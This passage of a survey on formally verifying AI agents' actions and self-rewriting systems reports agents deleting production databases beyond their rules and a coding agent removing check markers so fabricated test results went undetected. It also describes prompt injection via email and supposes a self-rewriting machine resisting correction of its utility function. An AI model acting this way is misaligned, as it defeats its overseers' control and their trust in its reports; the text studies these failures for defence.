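None of the methods above would have suggested that field directly. Tests like those in Verus-SpecGym would have caught the fault only if somebody had thought to include a deletion that was wrong because of a lawsuit. Claimcheck might have done better, because its description would have been something like "deletes only records older than the given number of days", and a good judge should notice that it doesn't mention what customers need. But Claimcheck couldn't have revealed that the lawyers kept a list.

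TiCoder would have asked the engineer who requested the code whether `purge(365)` should delete a fourteen-month-old order, and the engineer would have said yes. It would not have asked the company's lawyers, one of whom would probably have said that it depends on the order.

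## Checking an agent's planned actions against a written policy

An agent can do harm without writing faulty code if it calls a working function at the wrong time. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that supplies software to car rental firms. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds.

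According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the agent ran into a problem with a login credential during a routine task. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume and creating a new one, and searched the company's files for an API token, a kind of password that programs use. The token it found was meant for managing web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, describes the deletion in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier, and Railway's servers carried it out at once, as they would have for any script.

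The request would have passed every kind of check described so far. It was well-formed, the token was valid, and `volumeDelete` received the type of argument it takes. A sandbox test on a spare volume would have deleted that volume, as it should. A proof that `volumeDelete` deletes the volume it is given would not have helped either, because the function did that here.

The agent was also working under written rules. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked about the deletion, the agent replied that it had broken them. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes one of the rules, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that keeps the history of source code. Because `volumeDelete` is not a git command, a machine that enforced this rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion.

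Fortune (2025) reports a case from July 2025 in which the instruction was clearer. An agent made by Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze". The freeze was supposed to prevent any change to the live system, so it plainly covered the deletion.

Railway had recovered PocketOS's data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and it now lets users undo any deletion for 48 hours. An undo period works well for deletions because nobody has to predict which ones will be mistakes. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending a confidential email, need a check before the agent acts.

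### Verifying a plan before it runs

An agent normally calls a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In *Guardians of the Agents*, the programming-language designer Erik Meijer gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of her emails. One email tells the agent to send the summary to an outside address without telling her, and the agent obeys.

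Meijer proposes that the model first write its whole plan as a small program in a restricted language that can only call tools from a fixed list. Here the plan would be to fetch the emails, summarise them and return the summary. The model finishes the plan before it sees any email, so an email can't add a step. A malicious tool description or a dishonest user could still add one, so a checker compares the plan with a policy before anything runs.

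In a talk, *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) explains the comparison with a chatbot that someone had persuaded to sell a car for $1. The plan defines a set of possible deals, each with a customer c, a model m and a price p. The dealer's rules define the set of deals it allows, and the plan is safe if its set lies inside the dealer's. To find out, the checker uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied. It asks for values that make this true:

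Plan(c, m, p) ∧ p < floor(m)

where floor(m) is the lowest price the dealer will accept for model m. If the solver finds such a deal, the checker rejects the plan, and the model writes another. If the solver proves that there is none, the plan can run. Meijer thinks agents should be "guilty until proven safe", since a wrongly rejected plan costs little to replace.

The model can also supply the proof itself, as in Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code. Meijer (2026) recommends this approach in *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*.

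A plan can be safe in this sense and still do the wrong thing, so Meijer also wants to check that it does what the user asked and nothing else. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the plan deletes `*.txt`, meaning every text file. If the postcondition requires only that foo.txt and bar.txt are gone, the plan satisfies it. A frame condition states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the description of the deletion tool, requiring that files that don't match the pattern remain. To rule out this plan, the task also needs a frame condition requiring that all files except foo.txt and bar.txt remain.

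### Who gets paid: a worked example

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices and adopts the rule "text from an incoming email must never decide who is paid". A user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier, Northern Paper, and the agent writes this plan:

```
mail    = fetch_mail("Northern Paper invoice")
account = extract(mail, "account number")
amount  = extract(mail, "amount due")
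pay(account, amount)
```

This is dangerous because anyone can send an email that looks like an invoice and contains their own account number. The checker first translates the plan into facts about where each value comes from and where it goes:

```
from_email(mail)
copied(mail, account)
copied(mail, amount)
payee(account)
```

It then needs the policy in the same form. Meijer uses Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "this holds if all of these hold". With ← for "if", the policy is:

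```
tainted(x)  ←  from_email(x)
tainted(y)  ←  tainted(x) and copied(x, y)
violation   ←  tainted(x) and payee(x)
```

A tainted value is one that may contain text from an email. The solver looks for a way to derive `violation`. The first clause marks `mail` as tainted, and the second marks `account` and `amount` as tainted. Since `account` is also the payee, the third clause derives `violation`, and the checker rejects the plan. It can return the path from `mail` through `account` to `pay` as the reason. The facts are the same whatever the email contains, so the verdict applies to every possible email.

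The agent's next plan takes the account number from the company's own list of suppliers:

```
account = lookup(suppliers, "Northern Paper")
```

The name comes from the user's request, so only `mail` and `amount` are now tainted. The solver can't derive a violation, so the plan can run.

Now suppose the user asks the agent to pay whichever supplier has sent the latest invoice:

```
mail   = fetch_mail("latest invoice")
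sender = extract(mail, "sender")
amount = extract(mail, "amount due")
if sender == "Northern Paper":
    account = lookup(suppliers, "Northern Paper")
else:
    account = lookup(suppliers, "Southern Ink")
pay(account, amount)
```

No text from the email ends up in `account`, so the three clauses allow this plan. But the email does decide who is paid, because it determines which branch runs. To catch this, the checker has to record that `sender` controls the value of `account`, and the policy needs another clause:

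```
tainted(y)  ←  tainted(x) and controls(x, y)
```

With this clause, the checker rejects the plan. The company may not have wanted that, since identifying which supplier sent an invoice is a large part of the job. It probably meant that an email may select a supplier from the list but may never provide an account number. The original three clauses express that weaker rule quite well. Writing the policy as clauses forces the company to choose between two meanings that the English sentence left open.

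### What a monitor can enforce

Many guardrails for agents are monitors, which check each action just before the agent takes it, instead of examining a plan, and block the action if it would break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. His monitor observes one run of a program and stops it before a forbidden step. It has information about what has happened so far, but not about what will happen later or what would have happened in a different run.

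Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite point and can't be undone. "Never delete a production volume during a freeze" is one. Basin et al. (2012) mention another kind, access rules that depend on what a program has already done. A monitor could therefore have blocked the deletions at PocketOS and Replit without a theorem prover, provided it received every request and information about which data was live.

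However, a monitor can't make anything happen. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. A monitor can't enforce even some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource, because it would have to stop time from passing.

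The payment rule is beyond a monitor for another reason. Suppose the log of one run shows that an email arrived from Northern Paper and that the agent then paid Northern Paper. If the agent would have paid Northern Paper whatever the email contained, it kept the rule. If a different email would have led it to pay Southern Ink, it broke the rule. The log is the same in both cases. The rule is really about pairs of runs:

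for all runs r and r′ of the plan that start out identical except for the text of the email, payee(r) = payee(r′)

Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named such rules hyperproperties. A property is a set of runs and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so a program satisfies a hyperproperty only if the full set of its possible runs is one of those sets. DafnyCert's test for a strong specification has a similar form, since it compares two outputs for the same input.

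A checker that reads the plan can enforce the payment rule because it can reason about all the runs at once, which is why Schneider leaves compilers and theorem provers out of his result. A monitor has to enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. That rule prevents leaks but also blocks harmless messages. The equivalent here, "pay nobody after reading an email", would make the agent useless for paying invoices.

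The clauses are also slightly stricter than the rule about pairs. If both branches of the last plan looked up Northern Paper, the email would not affect who was paid, but the checker would still reject the plan under the clause about control.

### VeriGuard

Several groups have built systems that formally check an agent's actions or scripts, though they don't all prove the same thing. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a security request in plain language, such as that an agent may not email anyone outside the company. A language model turns the request into a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with a precondition and postcondition for the function. VeriGuard asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most likely reading if no user is available. It then tests the function and uses the Nagini verifier to prove that the function meets its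 conditions. Once the agent is running, the function checks each action before the agent takes it.

VeriGuard is therefore a monitor, and its proof is about the monitor's own code, not about the agent's plan.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against prompt injections and similar attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51.9% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, and none did with VeriGuard. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed during the attacks rose from 42.1% to 63.3%.

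The proofs probably contributed little to this. Just asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack, though the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added formal verification. On a separate set of tasks, with rules about what each user may do on websites, VeriGuard caught 99–100% of violations, depending on the model, but 5–9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate.

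The method also uses language models before and after the proof. One writes the formal conditions, which the user has to check. Another reads the agent's output and fills in the verified function's arguments. If the agent addresses an email to a colleague and a stranger, and this model passes only the colleague's address to the function, the function will approve the email.

### Astrogator

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, check AI-written scripts in Ansible, a language for configuring servers. Their system, Astrogator, compares a script with what the user asked for. The user's request becomes a formal query that is close enough to English for someone who doesn't know Ansible to read:

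```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
  to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

"Remote" means the server that the script configures, not the machine that runs Ansible. A plain request to copy a file doesn't specify which of the two is meant. Astrogator works out symbolically what the script would do to the server's files, users and software, and checks whether that matches the query.

Six models each wrote ten scripts for each of 21 tasks, or 1,260 in total, and 334 of them were correct according to tests. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct scripts (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). About a fifth of the scripts it accepted were wrong, compared with almost three-quarters of all the scripts. Many of the correct scripts it rejected differed only in a harmless detail, such as writing `LC_ALL="C"` instead of `LC_ALL=C`.

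Of the 70 incorrect scripts that Astrogator accepted, 49 were for a single task, copying a file from one place on the server to another. These 49 scripts instead copied a file from the machine running Ansible. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if that file had the right contents. It lists assumptions like this so that the user can reject them, but the experiment left out that step. On the other 20 tasks, Astrogator rejected about 98% of the incorrect scripts.

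Seven of the accepted scripts did more than the user had asked. Some were supposed to restart a server only if necessary but restarted it every time. This is the same kind of mistake as deleting `*.txt`, and a frame condition would exclude it. But Astrogator allows extra actions on purpose, because a good script may have to install git before it can download a project. Councilman and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that if a query calls for an action only under some condition, the script should not perform it when that condition is unmet.

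Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries themselves, so any mistakes in translating a request into a query would add to these rates.

### Soteria

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, the closest to Meijer's proposal. A model writes a plan with branches and loops, and the verifier Dafny checks that the plan obeys the policy for every result the tools might return. If Dafny finds a fault, the plan goes back to the model. In one test, the agent works for an airline. It may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it, and the amount of a refund must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. For the refund rule, the verifier tracks which tool results contributed to each value, much as the `copied` facts do above.

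Soteria also has a monitor that blocks any call that would break the formal rules. In 207 tasks with each of four models, the agents never violated the policy, but this is less impressive because He and colleagues counted violations of those same rules. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best of the other systems tested. It cost about 80 cents per task, more than twice as much.

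On the airline tasks, plan verification alone reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Only the monitor brought them to zero. Some plans never passed verification, and the agent used verified plans as a guide that it could depart from. In Meijer's design, the computer runs the verified plan directly, so the agent can't depart from it.

Soteria's plans can meet some requirements that a monitor can't enforce, such as the rule that after writing a file, the agent must read it back to confirm the contents. Dafny can check that every successful path through the plan includes this read.

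Large companies are also interested in this approach. Byron Cook, who founded the automated reasoning group at Amazon Web Services, is the guest on Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026).

### Wrong descriptions and missing rules

A plan checker relies on a description of what each tool does, rather than the code behind it. If the description is wrong, a plan can be proved to follow the policy and still break it. Before the PocketOS incident, a user who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent `volumeDelete` did not. If the policy had been "never delete anything irreversibly", and someone who knew only the website had written the description of `volumeDelete`, the solver would have approved the agent's plan. Requiring a volume to have a backup before an agent may delete it wouldn't have protected the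 data either, because the same request also deleted the backups, at least as far as the user could see.

The approved plan for paying Northern Paper has a similar weakness. It depends on no text from emails getting into the company's list of suppliers. If another agent updates the list whenever a supplier emails new bank details, a fraudster can get a false account number into the list, and the first agent will send money to that account. This could happen even if each agent's plan passes its own check.

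Soteria compares each tool's result with the tool's description and stops if they differ. This catches a wrong description, but only after the tool has run, which is too late to prevent a deletion.

The checker also has to cover everything the agent does. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Railway offered tools designed for agents, but the agent at PocketOS bypassed them and sent its request directly. A checker that covered only those tools would have missed the request. This is why Meijer restricts what a plan can contain and rejects Python, in which importing a package can change what addition does. Astrogator rejects any script that runs shell commands because it can't determine their effects, even though a few of those scripts were correct.

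A policy also misses any harm that nobody thought to list. Meijer's email rule forbids putting the contents of emails in the body of a message to an outside address. If the sending tool also accepts attachments, a plan could attach the summary and still satisfy the rule. It would be safer to list what is allowed, such as sending the summary only to the user. An omission from that list would block a safe plan instead of allowing a leak, and someone would probably notice and correct it. But a permitted action can still do harm. The payment rule restricts who is paid but lets the email set the amount, so a forged $90,000 invoice from Northern Paper would pass the check, and the agent would pay it.

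## Programs that rewrite themselves: from the Gödel machine to selection by tests

Soteria's policy and verifier stay the same however often the agent changes its plan. Some AI systems also change their own code, and one change may affect the code that reviews the next. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that checks rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

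### How the Gödel machine works

The initial program has two parts. One interacts with the environment, for instance by controlling a robot, and can use any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the program's own initial code
- the environment, as far as anyone knows how it reacts to what the machine does
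- the rewards and costs, and the utility function that combines them

A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where s is the state of the machine, Env the state of the environment, r(t) the reward at time t, and T the end of the machine's life. The search works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Besides axioms and what follows from them, a proof can include facts observed in the machine's memory.
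2. One of these programs also writes a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls `switchprog`.
3. If the proof ends with a line of the following form, the machine runs `switchprog`, which may replace everything, including the searcher:

u(run `switchprog` at time t) > u(keep the current program at time t)

Keeping the current program means continuing to search, so the utility on the right includes the benefit of any better rewrite the search would find later. Even a rewrite that improves the program fails the test if waiting would be better. The utility on the left includes the effects of every later rewrite the new program might make. A proof of this line would therefore show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite with such a proof "globally optimal".

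The proof doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the new version, whatever the machine uses it for. If the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever forever, the machine may even delete its proof searcher to save time.

All this assumes that the axioms are consistent. They must also be true, just as the assumption about customers had to be true in the argument for `purge`. If the axioms about the environment are wrong, a valid proof can support a harmful rewrite.

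### Why nobody has built a practical one

One difficulty is the time the search takes. In Schmidhuber's design, a small program's share of the running time shrinks exponentially with its length. If the share halves with each bit, and the program that writes the needed proof is 1,000 bits long, the search could take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as running that program directly. Schmidhuber hoped that the machine would find ways to speed up its own search. Language models can now write long proofs without such a search, so search time may no longer be the main obstacle.

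The axioms are harder to supply. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. Whether this seemingly useful change helps depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and the tool may make the model perform worse. Nobody has axioms from which one could prove how a new tool will affect a model.

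Even with good axioms, the machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a more general limit on gates, the procedures that accept or reject rewrites. In the general case, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every available improvement and reject everything else, because a rewrite's behaviour can depend on the gate's verdict. A rewrite could run a copy of the gate on its own code, then work badly if the copy accepts it and well if the copy rejects it. A gate can avoid both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections if it only compares scores from tests of limited length and has a known, finite list of candidates to try.

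The Gödel machine misses unprovable improvements. Schmidhuber doesn't consider this a serious weakness, because people can't prove them either. But people often adopt changes without a proof, and some of those changes turn out well.

### Löb's theorem

A further obstacle arises when the new version of a program also acts on proofs. The old version would have to prove that the new one acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever it has proved is true. If both use the same axioms, the old version generally can't prove the second claim.

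Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". The statement □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. One might expect T to prove this for every φ. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

If φ is "0 = 1", for instance, T can prove □φ → φ only if it proves 0 = 1, which would make T inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

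The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T also proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because the two are equivalent. T can also prove that it has proved ψ, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Combining these, T proves φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ.
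3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
4. Since T has proved ψ, it can prove □ψ. Together with step 2, this gives φ.

### Agents that approve their successors

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied this to agents that build other agents. An agent "tiles" if it would approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

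Suppose an agent takes an action b only if T proves b → G, meaning that the action achieves its goal G. It is considering whether to activate a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can read the successor's code and prove that if the successor does b, then □(b → G). To conclude that the goal will be achieved, it also needs

□(b → G) → (b → G)

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions where it already proves b → G. The agent would therefore have to prove b → G for each of its successor's actions in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can work out things the agent hasn't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

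The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. For example, if T₁ is T₀ plus an axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, an agent that uses T₁ can approve one that uses T₀. Stacking 100 such axioms allows 100 generations, but each generation has weaker axioms than the last, and the final one can't approve a successor in this way.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes two of their constructions. Each gives an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's proving power falls below a fixed level. Weaver considers the constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

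Weaver also discusses letting the second agent think but not act. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean that it can't change some of its own code. Similarly, in proof-carrying code, applications can't change the kernel's proof checker, so the kernel never needs a general theorem that everything an application proves is true.

The obstacle probably rules out many of the Gödel machine's more ambitious rewrites, those whose benefit depends on the new version's future proofs being true. The machine may still be able to double the speed of a subroutine, because the new version would reach the same conclusions as the old one in less time.

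Other researchers have changed the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three conditions about provability. One is that when T proves a statement, T can also prove that it has done so. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle by dropping one of the conditions.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of such agents, prefers to replace proof with probability. In *seeking collaborators*, a post from 2024, Demski had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, studied agents that choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible observation, by its expected utility. Their simplest argument has three steps:

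1. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting.
2. Utility depends only on outward behaviour.
3. The two policies are therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles all its actions in one calculation and never has to rely on a later decision. Their first theorem about agents that decide one action at a time also assumes that the agent's separate decisions don't work against one another, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". The second step is also a strong assumption for real programs, because it leaves out rewrites that help by making the program do the same thing in less computing time.

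*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Such a guarantee would have to be renewed when the period ends.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues gave up on proof and used benchmark scores instead. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The agent may rewrite this program but not the language model inside it, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the rewriting. Each round works as follows:

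1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature, and adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the collection of real software bugs, the best agents also attempt another 140.
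4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

A new agent can be kept even if it scores worse than its parent. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a system that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. Helpful changes included editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

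The table compares the first agent with the best one after 80 rounds. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Agent developed on | Tested on | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
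| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The best evidence that the agents really improved is their gains on models and benchmarks not used in the search. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of that gap is expected, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that were lucky on those tasks.

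Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes instead of each parent changing itself. Progress also suffered without the archive, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with time limits and restricted network access. They monitored the agents' scores and code changes, and the archive recorded where each change came from. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but one experiment showed why people needed to read the changes.

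The language model sometimes fabricated tool results, for example by reporting that tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this and scored each agent with an automatic check, which relied on markers that the agent's own code recorded whenever it really used a tool. One agent reduced the fabrication and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect 2 by removing the markers, against its instructions, so that the check could no longer detect fabrication. A system that kept the highest scorer would have kept the wrong agent. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw more of this cheating when they didn't hide it.

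### Successors and their scores

Later systems changed how the search picks parent agents and how much of the system it can rewrite. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how promising an agent is from its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), DGM-Hyperagents combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes in one program, so the system can also rewrite how it makes changes.

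*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. A later system by Liu and others solved 78.3% of a set with the same name, and 93.3% of the Polyglot tasks it was tested on. The two systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which search method is better. Chance alone can also easily shift a score on 60 tasks by six points.

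More freedom to rewrite also gives a system more ways to affect its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents edited both the code and its tests, and some raised their test results without improving the code they deployed. AIDE², another system that *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

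### Statistical guarantees

Even with sound tests, a gate that accepts every rewrite with a higher score will accept some that scored higher only by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that limits the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

The gate compares the old and new versions on freshly drawn tasks and keeps a score that starts at 1. In one simple form, each task that only the new version solves multiplies the score by 1.5, and each task that only the old version solves multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the new version when the score reaches 1/α. If the new version is no better, the score isn't expected to grow, and the probability that the gate ever accepts it is at most α.

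To cover a whole series of rewrites, Wu and colleagues divide a total error probability δ among the tests. The k-th test can use

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

because these values add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. If δ is 5%, the stake in the first test must reach 40, which takes at least ten tasks that only the new version solves. In the tenth test it must reach 2,200, which takes at least 19. Later improvements therefore need more evidence, and the gate may miss small ones.

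In one simulation, a gate accepted any change that scored better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. Wu and colleagues' theorem limits this to 5% if its assumptions hold. Their demonstration of a real learning system had only two attempted changes to an image classifier, one accepted and one rejected.

The guarantee also requires a protected layer that the system can't rewrite, containing the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of the error budget. This layer may also need to include anything the evaluator's checks rely on. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents couldn't reach the code that checked for fabricated tool results, but they could reach the markers that code relied on.

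A gate that must rule out even one bad change has to be strict. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the system worse by more than a chosen amount. Each accepted change makes the next test less strict, because one mistake would then be a smaller share of all accepted changes. A language model also uses the history to allocate more of the error budget to promising candidates, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model does this.

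Gao and colleagues tested their gate, TRUST, with two language models on three benchmarks of reading and programming. On average, 45.59% of the changes accepted by a simple gate that only required a higher score were not improvements, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain, 24.84 percentage points. Its guarantee assumes that reusing test tasks inflates the scores by no more than an amount chosen in advance, which may be hard to verify. The guarantee also treats a loss of 50 points the same as a loss of five if both exceed the tolerance.

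### What proofs and tests preserve

Suppose a company puts a self-rewriting agent in charge of its order database. The agent gets one point for every megabyte it frees and a large penalty for deleting any order less than a year old. A Gödel machine with this utility function could prove that a rewrite that deletes older orders sooner is an improvement, even if one of them is a fourteen-month-old order under legal hold. A rewrite that checked the lawyers' list of held orders would take time and earn no reward, so the machine would never adopt it.

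Schmidhuber argues that the machine can't replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises huge rewards, because it would first have to prove that the replacement is better by the present function. By the same rule, if the engineers wrote a corrected function that protected orders under legal hold, the machine would have no reason to adopt it, since fewer deletions mean fewer points under the old one. In principle, it could even prove that it should stop the engineers from installing the new function.

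With tests, the engineers could add a few orders under legal hold to the test database, and agents that deleted them would then score worse. But suppose the first agent asks for confirmation before it deletes more than 1,000 records, and no test measures this. A rewrite that removes this step would finish sooner and score at least as well. A statistical gate based on the score could therefore certify it as an improvement. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make the problem worse with each generation.

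## Proposals to prove that an AI system's effects on the world are safe

A Gödel machine needs true axioms about its environment, and Schmidhuber left it to others to supply them. Some researchers now propose supplying such axioms for AI systems in general. They would describe the relevant part of the world mathematically and then prove that an AI system's actions are safe according to that description.

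Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, is to build it so that it provably meets human requirements. They think people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define "guardrails" for them. An AI system would then have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, much as an application does in proof-carrying code, so nobody would need to understand the system itself. One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

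They would also replace some neural networks with ordinary programs. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted Python code from it, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a group of 17 researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, described a wider family of approaches. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three parts:

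- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The world model distinguishes this approach from ordinary program verification. The postcondition of `purge` relates the function's input to its output, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want to relate an AI system's input to outcomes such as whether somebody gets hurt. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

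Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a good test result depends on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably low, but the result may stop applying once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

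The three parts can be more or less rigorous, so Dalrymple and colleagues give each its own scale. Some of the levels are:

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges decide by intuition | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
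| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: fuzzing | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 covers tests that come with a formula for how much remains untested, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. Level 5, the top of the world-model scale, needs no model because the specification has to hold in every possible world. One system can mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

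### A tank that must stay below 10 bar

Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a gas tank whose pressure must never exceed 10 bar. Once a second, the system reads a gauge and decides whether the valve should be open for the next second. The system may be a neural network that nobody understands, but a few lines of ordinary code override it and close the valve whenever the gauge reads more than 9.5 bar.

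The world model consists of four assumptions:

1. The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar.
2. While the valve is open, the pressure rises by at most 0.3 bar per second.
3. While the valve is closed, the pressure doesn't rise.
4. The valve obeys every command at once.

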